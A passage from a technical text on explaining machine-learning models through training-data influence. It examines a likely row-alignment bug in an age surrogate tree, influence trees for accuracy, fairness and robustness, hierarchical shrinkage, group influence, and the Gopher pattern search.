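The claim about older women may still be true. Shpaner's table contains only eight women over 50, two of whom had a positive biopsy. With so few similar cases, a prediction for a woman of that age could easily depend on one or two records. Molnar had already computed $M$, so he could have tested this by averaging its rows and fitting another tree to the result. The current edition doesn't repeat the claim.

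### Scores attached to the wrong rows

The age tree appears to have a more serious problem, in step 4 of the procedure. The earlier code lists each woman's score and row number, from highest score to lowest, then joins this list to the feature table with the R function `cbind`, which matches rows by position. The feature table is still in its original order, so the code pairs the highest score with the first woman in the table, the second-highest with the second woman, and so on, regardless of whose scores they are.

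For example, suppose four women aged 18, 15, 34 and 52 have scores of 1, 4, 2 and 3. After the sorting and joining, the table gives them scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The 18-year-old, who had the least influence, now seems to have had the most.

In a table built like this, the scores fall from the first row to the last regardless of what the model has learned. A tree fitted to it can only describe how the women near the top of the table differ from those further down. Shuffling the scores among the women before sorting would produce the same tree.

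The order of the data file therefore matters. The script that prepares the data, *get cervical cancer dataset*, reads the file, selects columns and fills in missing values, but never reorders the rows. The first ten women are 18, 15, 34, 52, 46, 42, 51, 26, 45 and 44 years old, so the file is not strictly sorted by age. But six of these ten are over 40, compared with 53 of the 858 women in the whole file. If the rows were in random order, the chance of six or more women over 40 in the first ten would be less than 1 in 100,000. The misaligned table gives most of the very highest scores to older women, and those scores have the most weight when the algorithm looks for a split. The mistake alone could well produce a tree that splits on age.

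This conclusion comes from reading the code, not from running it. The figure's code caused problems on the build server, so the book loaded a saved image of the tree instead of running the code. Molnar could have made that image with a different version of the code. If the reading is right, the tree is no evidence that older women were the most influential, though they may still have been.

The sorted list still contains the row numbers, so replacing `cervical` with `cervical[df$id, ]` in the joining step puts the features in the same order as the scores. Adding the scores to the table before sorting would also work.

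The smoking tree doesn't have this problem. The code adds the single patient's row of $M$ to the feature table without sorting either, so every score stays with the right woman. The 18.5-year rule and the discovery of the 28-year-old are both still valid.

A mistake of this kind is easy to miss when the result is plausible. Molnar's other analyses of the same data had shown that predicted risk rises sharply after 40 and that age is one of the most important features, and he mentions both findings next to the age tree. Neither is evidence of which women influence the model, but they make a split on age look unsurprising.

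### The penguin trees

The current edition applies the procedure to a random forest that predicts a penguin's sex from its species, body mass, flipper length, bill length and bill depth. The forest is right for 92% of the birds outside the training set. The global tree shows that penguins with deep bills were the most influential. A second tree, for the prediction on the eighth penguin, picks out birds with both deep bills and high body mass. The text describes deep-billed birds as the most influential "for the support vector machine", a phrase evidently left over from the earlier edition.

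The current chapter includes no code or mention of a correction, so it is unclear whether the scores in the global penguin tree are matched to the right birds. If the old joining step is still in use, a rule about deep bills would appear whenever deep-billed birds came first in the training table. Anyone can check this, because the data are public and training 222 forests on so few rows takes little time.

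Even if the alignment is correct, "deep bills" could mean two things. In *Data and Models*, bill depth and body mass have a correlation of −0.47 across all the penguins, but within each species heavier birds have deeper bills. The chapter explains the reversal by saying that Gentoo penguins are heavier and have deeper bills. That can't be right, because the overall correlation can only turn negative if the heavier species has shallower bills.

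A cut on bill depth might therefore separate the lighter species from the Gentoos, or large birds from small ones of the same species. Only the second distinction has much to do with sex. Replacing each bird's bill depth with its difference from the species average, or fitting a separate tree for each species, would help to show which distinction a cut makes. Molnar's most accurate model for these data, a set of logistic regressions, also treats the species separately.

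The global tree could also reflect chance, because a random forest samples rows and features at random as it builds its trees. The chapter doesn't report how much the predictions change when only the random seed differs, so it is unclear whether even the highest influence score exceeds this variation. Reusing the same seed would not remove the variation, because the same random numbers select different rows once a row is missing.

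## Trees that show which data help accuracy, fairness or robustness

In *What Data Benefits My Classifier?*, Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2024) fit trees to signed scores, whereas Molnar uses absolute scores. They also fit a separate tree for each of three influence targets: the loss on a validation set, the gap between a model's predictions for two groups of people, and the loss on validation cases that an attacker has altered. The same training example can improve one of these and worsen another.

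The scores come from influence functions, mostly for logistic regression. Computing them took 1.7 seconds on a bank's marketing data with 18,292 training examples. TMC-Shapley, which values each example by retraining the model on many subsets of the data, took 11.2 hours.

### One formula for three targets

Let $f(\hat\theta)$ be any quantity that should be low. The estimated change in $f$ after removing training example $i$ is

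$$I_f(i) = \nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta).$$

This is the earlier formula with $f$ in place of the test loss. Chhabra and colleagues sum the second derivatives in $H$ instead of averaging them, so the formula needs no separate factor $\frac1n$. An example helps if its score is positive, which means that removing it would raise $f$, and does harm if its score is negative.

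For accuracy, $f$ is the total loss on the validation set. For fairness, it is the demographic parity gap,

$$f_{\text{DP}} = \left|\,E[\hat p \mid g=1] - E[\hat p \mid g=0]\,\right|,$$

where $\hat p$ is the predicted probability and $g$ marks which of two groups a person belongs to. If a model gives men an average probability of 0.30 of earning a high income and women 0.10, the gap is 0.20. The validation labels play no part in it. Chhabra and colleagues also try equal opportunity, which compares the two groups' average loss among people whose true label is positive. Ghosh, Sattigeri and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife*, had already used both kinds of fairness to choose which training examples to drop, but without a tree to describe them.

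For robustness, Chhabra and colleagues alter every validation case with an attack designed for linear models. A logistic regression with coefficients $\theta$ and intercept $b$ predicts the positive class when $\theta^\top x+b$ is above zero. The attack replaces $x$ with

$$x' = x-\gamma\,\frac{\theta^\top x+b}{\theta^\top\theta}\,\theta,\qquad \gamma>1,$$

which gives $\theta^\top x'+b=(1-\gamma)(\theta^\top x+b)$. With $\gamma=1.1$, a value of 2 becomes −0.2, so the case lands just across the decision boundary. The influence target is the loss on these altered cases with their original labels.

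Because the loss gradient in logistic regression is $-r_i x_i$, all three scores have the form

$$I_f(i) = -\,r_i\,\left(v_f^\top x_i\right),\qquad v_f=H^{-1}\nabla f(\hat\theta).$$

The residual $r_i$ is the same for every target, so changing the target only changes $v_f$, the direction in which an example's features count. For demographic parity, $v_f$ roughly points from the features of the group with lower predictions towards those of the group with higher predictions. An example with label 1 that resembles the favoured group then gets a negative score, because it widens the gap. The same features with label 0 get a positive score. A tree that sees only the features would average these two scores, which largely cancel.

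### Growing and shrinking the tree

Chhabra and colleagues' procedure has four steps:

1. Append each training example's label to its features.
2. Compute its signed influence on the chosen target.
3. Grow a regression tree that predicts the influence, with the same squared-error splits as in Molnar's procedure.
4. Apply hierarchical shrinkage, which makes the predictions of the leaves less extreme.

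The last step comes from *Hierarchical Shrinkage* (Agarwal, Tan and colleagues, 2022). A leaf with few examples has an unreliable mean, so the method pulls it towards the means of the nodes above it. Let $m_0$ be the mean score at the root, $m_w$ the mean in the leaf, and $N_j$ the number of examples in node $j$ on the path between them. The prediction becomes

$$\hat h = m_0+\sum_{j=1}^{w}\frac{m_j-m_{j-1}}{1+\lambda/N_{j-1}},$$

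where $\lambda$ sets the amount of shrinkage. With $\lambda=0$, the sum collapses to the leaf mean.

Suppose the root holds 1,000 examples with a mean of 0, the next node 50 examples with a mean of −0.40, and the leaf 5 examples with a mean of −1.20. With $\lambda=50$, the prediction is

$$0+\frac{-0.40}{1+50/1000}+\frac{-0.80}{1+50/50}=-0.381-0.400\approx-0.78.$$

The first step down the path keeps 95% of its size because it starts from a node with 1,000 examples, while the second starts from a node with 50 and keeps only half. Agarwal and colleagues compare this with a simpler method that shrinks the leaf's value directly towards the root's, according to the number of examples in the leaf. That method would give $-1.20/(1+50/5)=-0.11$ and lose nearly everything learned from the 50 examples.

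Because the formula uses the size of the parent node, its effect depends on a leaf's position in the tree. If the same five examples split off directly from the root, their prediction would be −1.14. Shrinkage therefore has little effect on a first split that isolates a few extreme scores. Shrinkage can also change the sign of a leaf's prediction. If the leaf in the example had a mean of +0.30, the shrunken prediction would be −0.03, so the tree would rate apparently helpful examples as slightly harmful.

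A root mean of 0 is realistic because, without a penalty on the coefficients, the gradients of the training losses sum to zero at the optimum, and so do the scores for any target. Some examples then have negative scores even if the data contain no errors. A negative leaf shows that its examples pull the model in an unhelpful direction, which doesn't necessarily mean that something is wrong with them.

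Agarwal and colleagues prove that the method is equivalent to ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) if each split in the tree supplies one input. For regression trees with 15 leaves, the method raised the share of variance explained by an average of 9.8% in relative terms. A replication, *[Re] Hierarchical Shrinkage*, found that it usually improves predictions.

Hierarchical shrinkage can't make a deep tree easier to read, though Chhabra and colleagues introduce it for that purpose. It keeps every split and changes only the numbers in the leaves. Limiting the depth would make the tree shorter, and the released code does this. In *InfDataSel*, the paper's repository, anshuman23 describes ordinary trees of reduced height and refers anyone who wants hierarchical shrinkage to another package.

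### Tests of the scores

Chhabra and colleagues first tried the method on 150 training points and 100 validation points from two round clusters in the plane. The trees divide the plane into helpful and harmful regions. Most of the plane is helpful for accuracy, but most of it is harmful for fairness because the positive class consists largely of the majority group and the negative class largely of the minority. This is expected from the formula for $v_f$.

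They then left out 125 of the 150 points one at a time, retraining after each removal. The rank correlation between estimated and actual influence was 0.99 for each of the three targets. This is good evidence for the scores, but in an easy case, because with three coefficients and 150 points the average leverage is only 0.02 and the missing division by $1-h$ hardly matters. The test also compares only influence functions with retraining, and does not include the tree's predictions.

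The same is true of the main experiments, on four real datasets.

| Dataset | Training examples | Features | The model predicts | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 18,292 | 51 | Whether a client will take out a term deposit | Men and women |
| Adult | 30,162 | 102 | Whether income exceeds $50,000 | Men and women |
| CelebA | 62,497 | 39 | Whether a person in a photograph is smiling | Men and women |
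| Jigsaw Toxicity | 18,000 | 385 | Whether a tweet is toxic | Black people and others |

For each target, Chhabra and colleagues removed up to 5% of the training data, starting with the examples that had the most negative influence scores, and retrained the model. Fairness and robustness on the test sets improved a great deal, while removing random examples did not help. Accuracy hardly changed except on Bank, where it rose by 10%. Because the examples were chosen by their raw influence scores, without using the trees, these results don't show whether the trees are accurate. To test a tree, one could remove the examples for which it predicts the lowest scores and measure how much of the improvement remains.

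Chhabra and colleagues suggest that accuracy was already near its best. The formula gives a reason to expect little improvement. At the optimum the training gradients cancel, and the validation gradients nearly cancel too if both sets come from the same population. $\nabla f$ is therefore small for the validation loss, and what remains mostly reflects chance differences between the two samples. Training doesn't minimise the parity gap or the loss on attacked cases, so their gradients can stay large.

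An accuracy tree should therefore be more informative when the training data differ from the validation data for a reason, such as wrong labels. In another experiment, Chhabra and colleagues fed the model ten batches of data with a third of the labels flipped, and removed up to a tenth of each batch by influence score. This improved accuracy on every dataset except Bank.

Removing training examples based on their influence is also less reliable for neural networks. Chhabra and colleagues obtained similar results with a small network, but *Layer-Aware Influence for Online Data Valuation Estimation* (2025) found that on image datasets, deleting harmful examples and retraining often did worse than ordinary training. The method tended to work on text, where training starts from a pretrained language model.

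### What the fairness and robustness scores leave out

The fairness score describes the effect of small changes in the training data. Removing examples with negative scores closes the gap between groups and can then open it in the other direction, so that the model favours the group it used to disadvantage. anshuman23 warns about this and explains that the reported results count any gap below zero as zero. A model whose gap has reversed would therefore look perfectly fair in those results.

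A narrower gap may also come from worse predictions. In one test on data about drug use, where an attacker had planted misleading training points, trimming reduced the gap from 0.225 to 0.090 but lowered accuracy from 0.657 to 0.616. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) simulated a related remedy, which changes the weights of training examples instead of deleting them, and found that errors can shift onto smaller groups in which the positive label is more common. Its advice to check each group's error rate also applies to a fairness tree, since an example in a "helpful" leaf may narrow the gap by making the model wrong more often about one group.

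The robustness scores measure how training data affect accuracy on one fixed set of altered cases, which the formula does not update when the model changes. In the toy data, removing ten training points raised accuracy on those cases from 0.01 to 0.42. The cases all sit just beyond the old boundary, so a small shift of the boundary can put many of them back on the right side. But if the attacker reran the attack on the retrained model, it would push every case across the new boundary, and the model would again misclassify every case it had classified correctly before the attack. A robustness tree therefore does not identify training data that make a linear model hard to attack.

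### Choosing images to label

Only one of the main experiments, on active learning, depends on the tree's predictions. In active learning, a model starts with a few labelled examples and a large unlabelled pool, and the aim is to choose which examples an expert should label next. The influence function can't score the pool directly because an example's gradient depends on its label, so a tree predicts the scores from the features alone.

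Chhabra and colleagues used 1,151 retina images, which a model had to classify by whether the patient had diabetic retinopathy. They fitted the tree to the influence scores of the labelled images without using the labels as inputs. In each of ten rounds, they selected the ten unlabelled images with the highest predicted influence on accuracy, added their labels and retrained the model. The method beat random choice and four established strategies in most rounds, including the last.

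So the tree must have learned something that carries over to new images. Without labels, however, it learns something different from the trees that Chhabra and colleagues present as explanations. Among examples with the same features, the average score is

$$-\left(P(y=1\mid x)-\hat p(x)\right)\,v_f^\top x,$$

the difference between the true and the predicted probability, multiplied by the part of the score that does not depend on the label. If the model's probabilities were right everywhere, this average would be zero for every $x$ and the tree would have only chance to fit. What it can find are regions where the model is systematically too high or too low and where this affects the validation loss. Those are sensible places to ask for more labels. But the experiment can't show whether a tree fitted with labels correctly describes which existing examples help, and it tests only the ranking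 at the top, since the ten selected images are all that matter in each round.

### How well the trees fit, and whether anyone can read them

Neither the main text nor the appendix with all twelve trees for the real datasets reports fidelity. This is surprising because cross-validation, the usual way to choose $\lambda$, measures how well the tree predicts the scores of held-out examples. There is some reason to expect a poor fit. The score multiplies a residual, which the tree doesn't receive, by a weighted sum of all the features, and a short tree can test only a few of them. The fit could still be good if one or two features dominate $v_f$.

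For logistic regression, one can check this without a tree. The vector $v_f$ has one entry per feature, and combining it with the residuals gives the exact influence scores. If the features are on a common scale, the largest entries show which features matter most for accuracy, fairness or robustness. If the tree splits on features with small entries, those splits probably reflect correlated features or chance.

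The tree that Chhabra and colleagues chose for the main text predicts influence on fairness in the tweet dataset. Of that dataset's 385 features, 384 are coordinates of an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces for each text. A reader can put a split on the label into words, but can't tell what kind of tweet a condition such as "coordinate 212 is below 0.03" selects. A tree with such splits could predict influence well without explaining it. Splits on the named columns of Adult and Bank are much easier to understand.

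### When a total score hides opposite effects

Signed scores can cancel across classes, as they can across individual test cases. If removing an example would raise the loss on class A by 0.9 and lower the loss on class B by 0.8, its total score is only 0.1.

In *What Is The Performance Ceiling of My Classifier?*, Nahin, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compute a separate influence score for each class, so each training example has a list of scores, (0.9, −0.8) in this case. An example helps every class if all its scores are positive and harms every class if they are all negative. If the signs are mixed, it helps some classes and harms others.

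Trade-offs are common near the optimum. If there are two classes and the gradients of the whole validation set nearly cancel, the gradient of one class is nearly the opposite of the other, so the two scores of each training example are nearly opposite too. Nahin and colleagues found this pattern in artificial data with 350 examples per class, no wrong labels and a boundary too curved for logistic regression to follow. The pairs of scores lay roughly on a straight line, and examples that helped one class hurt the other about as much.

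A second artificial dataset had 300 examples per class, with the labels flipped for 50 examples from one class and 20 from the other. The examples with wrong labels tended to score negatively for both classes, whereas most of the others helped one class and harmed the other. Removing the examples with two negative scores and repeating the procedure eliminated all the wrong labels after three rounds. Adding the two scores together would not separate these errors as clearly, because a correctly labelled example can also have a negative total if it harms one class more than it helps the other.

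The class scores also predict how removing training examples changes a neural network's accuracy. On two image datasets and two text datasets, Nahin and colleagues removed the 10% of examples most helpful or most harmful to each class and retrained the networks. The summed scores had a rank correlation above 0.8 with the actual changes in accuracy, including changes in classes the researchers had not targeted.

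They then used the scores to reweight the training data for a single pass. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of one weak class rose from 0.699 to 0.811, but this compares the model with its state one pass earlier, so part of the gain may come from ordinary training. Compared with a normal pass from the same starting point, the reweighted pass improved accuracy on the three targeted classes by between 1.1 and 2.4 percentage points.

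Using a single score to choose which data to keep is especially risky for rare classes. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) found that TMC-Shapley gave lower values to the rarer class in a dataset of simulation outcomes, so deleting low-value examples could make that class even rarer. *CS-Shapley* (2022) reduces the difference by treating accuracy on an example's own class separately from accuracy on the other classes. For fairness, *IFFair* (2025) similarly adds up an example's influence on each group of people separately before combining the results.

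Nahin and colleagues don't fit trees to their scores, but Chhabra and colleagues' procedure could easily do so, with one tree for each class. With ten classes, a single tree that predicts the whole list of scores would make the classes easier to compare. Each leaf would show the average effect of its examples on every class, so it could reveal a large gain for one class and a large loss for another even when the total is near zero.

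## Describing influential groups with rules

The trees in the last two sections predict how much a model would change if one training example were removed. These scores can miss data the model depends on, because another example may make up for the missing one.

### When every single score is zero

A one-nearest-neighbour classifier gives each case the label of the closest training example. If every training example occurs twice, removing one copy leaves an identical one, so no prediction changes and every leave-one-out score is zero. A surrogate fitted to these scores predicts zero for every example, so it has perfect fidelity even though it implies that no training data matter.

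Yet this classifier consists entirely of its training data. With two examples labelled A at 1 and two labelled B at 4, it labels a case at 2 as A. Removing one of the examples at 1 doesn't change that label, but removing both changes it to B. A better surrogate wouldn't reveal this joint effect, because the scores for single examples don't capture it.

In a linear regression, duplicate points mask less of each other's influence, but still much of it. Duplicating each of the six points used earlier leaves the fitted line unchanged. Removing one copy of the point at $x=8$ then raises the prediction there by 0.33, while removing both raises it by 1.9, almost six times as much.

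### Why group influence is not a sum

Group influence is the change in the influence target $f$ when a whole set $S$ of training examples disappears at once:

$$I_f(S)=f(\hat\theta_{-S})-f(\hat\theta).$$

Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give an exact formula for one regression coefficient that shows why single scores don't add up to this. For a regression with one feature and no intercept, removing $S$ lowers the slope by

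$$\hat\beta-\hat\beta_{-S}=\frac{\sum_{i\in S}x_ie_i}{\sum_{i\notin S}x_i^2},$$

where $e_i$ is the residual from the full fit. The numerator is a sum over the removed examples, but the denominator covers only the examples that remain, so it shrinks as the set grows. Each removal therefore makes the next one count for more.

Suppose the squared features of all examples sum to 100. Example A has $x_ie_i=10$ and $x_i^2=5$, while B and C each have $x_ie_i=6$ and $x_i^2=40$. Removing A alone lowers the slope by $10/95=0.105$, and removing B or C alone lowers it by $6/60=0.1$. Removing A and B lowers it by $16/55=0.29$, but removing B and C lowers it by $12/20=0.6$, three times the sum of their separate effects. Someone who picked the most influential example first and then searched for a second to remove with it would start with A and miss the most influential pair, B and C.

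Konrad and Kuschnig's algorithm does find it. It ranks the examples by $x_ie_i+\eta x_i^2$, takes the top $k$, sets $\eta$ to the influence of that set, and repeats until the set stops changing. In the example with $k=2$, it starts at $\eta=0$ and picks A and one of the others, then sets $\eta$ to 0.29, which moves B and C to the top. Trying every set of 10 examples out of 100 would take about 200 days at a microsecond per set, but the algorithm typically needs only three rounds, even with a million examples.

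In two of seven trials of small loans, removing a single observation reverses the sign of the estimated effect, and removing 15 is enough in all seven. The best set of a given size to remove often doesn't contain the best smaller set, so ranking examples individually can't always find the best set.

The result is still a list of rows, though. It may include examples with nothing in common except their combined effect on the coefficient.

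### How much single scores reveal about groups

Influence functions estimate a group's influence by adding up its members' scores. In a tree fitted to these scores, the estimate for each leaf is therefore the leaf's mean score multiplied by the number of examples in it. In the duplicated regression, adding the estimates for the two copies at $x=8$ gives 0.40, but the actual change is 1.9.

Influence estimates can rank groups by their effect much more accurately than they predict the size of each effect. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) trained logistic regressions on five datasets, including hospital records, emails and handwritten digits. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. They made most groups coherent, for instance by choosing examples with similar values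 of one feature, so that removing a group would change the model a lot. Across the datasets and influence targets, the estimated and actual effects had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. The estimates usually had the right sign but were too small, often by a wide margin.

So the leaves of a tree fitted to influence-function scores may be in roughly the right order. But Koh and colleagues also showed that the order can be wrong. When all the removed examples are copies of one another, the estimate is too small by a factor that depends on how many similar examples remain. In linear regression, the factor is $1/(1-kh)$ for $k$ copies that each have leverage $h$, which gives 4.8 for the two copies at $x=8$. If the factor is large for some groups and close to 1 for others, the ranking changes. Koh and colleagues also built groups in artificial data for which the estimated effect and a more accurate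 approximation had opposite signs.

They then asked which properties of a group predict its influence, which amounts to an influence surrogate with one row per group. In a task about whether chemicals cause diseases, each group consisted of the examples labelled by one automatic rule. Rules that labelled more examples had more influence, but more accurate rules did not. The number of examples mattered partly because each rule gave only positive or only negative labels, so removing a rule that labelled many examples changed the balance between the classes. In a second task, where crowdworkers had written the examples, the number of examples a worker contributed didn't predict the worker's influence.

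Boosted trees are a harder case. Brophy and colleagues found that leave-one-out retraining reliably identifies the single most influential example for a prediction but is poor at finding the most influential set. When they removed between 0.1% and 2% of the training data, starting with the highest-ranked examples, the loss on the test case rose only slightly more than after random removal. On average, removing the top two examples had less effect than removing only the top one.

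Recalculating the leave-one-out scores after each removal helped, but BoostIn and LeafRefit, which hold the splits fixed, still overtook leave-one-out as the sets grew. Brophy and colleagues think fixed splits help because the scores then depend mainly on how similar the training examples are to the test case. So a surrogate could reproduce the leave-one-out scores of boosted trees perfectly and still be a bad guide to which groups matter.

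### How Gopher searches for patterns

One can start with groups of training examples that are easy to describe and estimate the influence of each, instead of scoring examples first and then looking for groups. *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging* (Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) does this with a system called Gopher. It estimates influence on a fairness gap between two groups of people, measured on test data. Each candidate group of training examples is defined by a pattern such as "female and aged 45 or over".

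Exact copies are no problem for this approach, because they have the same features and any pattern that covers one also covers the other.

Gopher calls the relative fall in the gap $F$ after removing a set $S$ the set's responsibility:

$$R(S)=\frac{F(\hat\theta)-F(\hat\theta_{-S})}{F(\hat\theta)}.$$

If removing the set narrows the gap from 0.20 to 0.09, its responsibility is 0.55. Removing most of the data could also close the gap but would explain little. Gopher therefore ranks patterns by responsibility divided by support, the share of training examples that a pattern covers.

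The search has five steps:

1. List every pattern with a single condition, such as "age below 45" or "gender is female". Grouping numerical values into ranges avoids near-copies such as "hours below 40" and "hours below 42".
2. Discard patterns whose support is below a threshold, which is 5% in the main experiments.
3. Estimate the responsibility of each remaining pattern.
4. Merge pairs of patterns that differ in only one condition. Keep the longer pattern if it has enough support and more responsibility than both of the patterns it came from. Repeat until no new patterns appear.
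5. Sort all the patterns by responsibility divided by support. Go down the list and skip any pattern that overlaps too much with one already chosen.

The support threshold shortens the search without missing any pattern that meets it. Adding a condition to a pattern can never increase the number of rows it matches, so when a pattern matches too few rows, the search can skip every longer version of it.

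The rule for keeping merged patterns is riskier. Suppose a pattern covers half the data and has a responsibility of 0.30, and adding a condition narrows it to 5% of the data and lowers its responsibility to 0.27. Gopher ranks patterns by responsibility per row, which is nine times higher for the longer pattern, but the search discards that pattern because its total responsibility is lower. The search usually keeps a longer pattern only if the rows it leaves out were, on balance, making the model fairer.

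Gopher estimates a group's influence with second-order influence functions. These add a correction to the sum of the individual scores, which depends on the group's size and on how the curvature of the loss on the group differs from the curvature on the whole dataset. Pradhan and colleagues compared this estimate and the plain sum with the results of retraining for three kinds of model on a small credit dataset. The second-order estimate was closer to the retraining results, and computing it was up to 10,000 times faster than retraining when the removed group was small.

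The overlap filter measures the share of a pattern's rows that an already chosen pattern also covers, so the result depends on the order in which Gopher chooses patterns. If a pattern with 50 rows lies entirely inside one with 400, Gopher skips the small pattern when it has already chosen the large one. But if it chose the small one first, only an eighth of the large pattern's rows overlap, so Gopher may still choose the large one.

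Finally, Gopher looks for a change to the group's features that would narrow the gap without deleting any rows. It applies the same change, such as adding eight working hours or replacing "never married" with "divorced", to every row in the group. To find the best change, it estimates the retrained model with one step of gradient descent, adjusts the features in the direction that narrows the gap most, and moves any impossible value to the nearest valid one.

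### What it found

Pradhan and colleagues tested Gopher on three datasets. They compared groups by age in the German Credit data (1,000 people with credit ratings), by gender in the Adult income data (about 48,000 people), and by race in data on 72,548 people stopped by the New York police.

For a logistic regression on the credit data, the top pattern was "female and aged 45 or over". It covers 5% of the training rows, and when Pradhan and colleagues retrained the model without those rows, the gap fell by 55.2%. The reported percentages fit a training set of 800, so the pattern covers about 40 people. The older people in the top patterns were mostly labelled as good credit risks, but Gopher's patterns don't show this because they contain only features.

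They also compared Gopher with an influence surrogate, a regression tree fitted to first-order influence scores. From each tree they took the nodes with the largest total influence and read off the conditions that led to them. The table gives the share of training rows that each pattern covers, and then the fall in the gap after retraining.

| Dataset and model | Gopher's top three patterns | The tree's top three patterns |
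|---|---|---|
| German Credit, logistic regression | 5.0%: 55.2%<br>6.3%: 35.8%<br>5.1%: 14.8% | 6.1%: 32.3%<br>5.6%: 33.1%<br>12.9%: 8% |
| Adult, neural network | 7.9%: 12.0%<br>6.3%: 11.0%<br>7.4%: 6.0% | 10.9%: 9.8%<br>13.2%: 10.8%<br>5.9%: 11% |
| Police stops, logistic regression | 16.9%: 25.6%<br>13.0%: 13.7%<br>7.0%: 8.2% | 13.2%: 27%<br>two larger patterns with smaller falls, one of only 0.15% |

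Gopher has a clear advantage on the credit data, although even there the advantage depends on the library used to train the model. The tree in the table comes from a model trained with scikit-learn, and it splits first on the instalment rate. When Pradhan and colleagues trained the model with PyTorch instead, the tree split first on age, and its top two patterns were consistent with Gopher's. The tree is a fragile explanation because it changes this much between two versions of the same model.

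The results on the other two datasets are less one-sided. The tree's best pattern for police stops covers fewer rows than Gopher's and narrows the gap more. On the income data, the tree's third pattern removes more bias per row than any of Gopher's three. The comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to searching for rules, because Gopher also uses better group estimates and ranks by influence per row, while the tree's patterns come from total influence.

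The group estimate can also miss an influential pattern, as it did on the income data. The condition "married" covers about 47% of the rows, and removing them eliminates almost all of the bias. Pradhan and colleagues say that this pattern is not in the top three because its score is low. But dividing the fall in bias after retraining by the support gives about 2, compared with 1.5, 1.8 and 0.8 for the patterns that Gopher reported. The score must have been low because it used estimated influence, and they found that second-order estimates greatly understated influence for this neural network.

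Missing the "married" pattern is unfortunate because it reflects a known fault in the data more directly than any of the three reported patterns. The income column gives household income for married people, and the married people in the data are more often men.

The suggested updates reduce the gap more than removal in some cases and less in others. Changing the 40 or so older women in the credit data to men under 45 reduces the gap by 42.0%, less than removing them does. For the third police pattern, an update reduces the gap by 13.7%, compared with 8.2% for removal. An update can show which features of a group affect the gap, but its success is not evidence that the original values were wrong. For example, changing these women's age and gender would not be a sensible way to correct the credit data.

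### Choosing between rules and a tree

A tree puts every training example in exactly one leaf. If it splits on gender first, a group of older men and women is divided among at least two leaves, which may not look important individually. A rule search can report that group directly, along with another group that shares some of its members.

The effects of different patterns aren't additive, however. The three patterns for the credit data reduce the gap by 55.2%, 35.8% and 14.8%. If these effects were additive, removing all three groups would reduce the gap by 105.8%, which would reverse it. Retraining without all three groups would show their combined effect.

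A tree also describes the whole training set, including the examples that have little influence or make the model fairer. Gopher reports only a few groups and makes no prediction about the rest, so fidelity, as defined for surrogates, does not apply to it. Instead, one can check each pattern by removing the rows it matches and retraining once.

Rules take longer to find than a tree, which needs one score per training example and is then quick to fit. On the credit data, Gopher searched almost 17,000 patterns with up to four conditions in about 18 seconds. Allowing up to six conditions raised the number of patterns to more than 116,000 and the search time to almost 25 minutes. For the neural network on the income data, preparing the gradients and curvature took about 30 minutes and the search another 56 seconds. Retraining that network once takes more than 10 seconds, so retraining it for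 each of 17,000 patterns would take about two days.

When the influence target is a single regression coefficient, Konrad and Kuschnig's formula requires less computation. If the adjustment for other features stays fixed, the formula gives a pattern's exact influence from only two sums over the pattern's rows, so the search wouldn't need an approximation.

Random forests need a different method because Gopher's estimates require a loss that can be differentiated twice. *Example-based Explanations for Random Forests using Machine Unlearning* (2024) introduces FairDebugger, which searches for patterns using machine unlearning, a family of techniques for removing training data from a model without retraining it from scratch. For each pattern, FairDebugger reports the support and how much removing the matching data reduces bias and accuracy. The accuracy measure is a useful addition because Gopher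 only penalises large patterns, and a small one can still be important for accuracy.

### Chance findings among thousands of patterns

The more patterns a search covers, the higher the best score will be by chance. Among 17,000 independent groups with no real effect, the highest score would typically be about four standard deviations above the average. Gopher's patterns overlap, so they amount to fewer independent attempts, but the problem remains. The support threshold helps by excluding very small groups, whose averages vary most.

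Retraining doesn't solve this problem, because it only shows whether the influence estimate was right. Gopher looks for patterns that narrow the gap on the test data, and Pradhan and colleagues report the improvement on the same data, which for the credit dataset is about 200 people. A pattern may narrow the gap partly because of who happens to be among them, and retraining would reproduce that effect. Measuring the gap on people the search never used would be a better test.

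*Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) presents a formal test of whether the most influential set in a linear regression has unusually large influence. The test divides the rest of the data into blocks, finds the most influential set in each, and uses the influence of these sets to estimate how large the maximum influence would normally be. From this estimate, it gives the probability of a maximum at least as large as the observed one.

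Some large effects are not excessive by this standard. In the Adult data, removing the most influential 1% of people can raise the coefficient for being male from 0.062 to 0.099 or lower it to 0.021, and both changes are within the expected range. So is the change in data on law students, where removing 77 people reverses the sign of a coefficient for race. But in a dataset of Boston house prices, removing six observations shrinks the coefficient for crime from −0.108 to −0.035, and the test gives a probability of 0.001.

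The test allows any set of rows, but Gopher searches only sets that a short pattern can describe, so the test's probabilities don't apply to Gopher. A simple alternative is to shuffle the single-example scores among the rows, run the pattern search on their sums, and repeat this many times. If the best pattern in the shuffled data often scores as high as the best pattern in the original data, the original result is probably due to chance.

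*Statistically Testing Training Data for Unwanted Error Patterns using Rule-Oriented Regression* (2025) fits a regression built from if-then rules to the training data, tests the rules for significance, and traces the significant ones back to the records that activate them most strongly. An alternative is to remove records one at a time, but according to the paper, a single removal may barely change a rule's significance. A significant rule shows that a pattern is present in the data, but one would still have to remove the matching records and retrain to find out whether a model depends on it.

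## Features for text, images and language models

A rule such as "female and aged 45 or over" is possible because the table has columns for gender and age, but a photograph has no such columns. If a surrogate is given the brightness of every pixel, it splits on individual pixels, which means nothing to a reader, and a dog that moves slightly to the left covers different pixels. Embedding coordinates are just as hard to interpret, as in the tweet tree. Tokens, the words and word pieces that a language model processes, are more readable, but whether a document contains "not" reveals little about what kind of document it is.

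To describe influential text or images, researchers have to supply readable features or learn them. They have labelled whole examples, traced influence to parts of an example, and used concepts that the network represents.

### Labelling the examples

The simplest solution is to label each training example, for instance by topic or difficulty, and compare the average influence for each label. This is already a small influence surrogate, which takes an example's label as its only input and predicts the average influence for that label.

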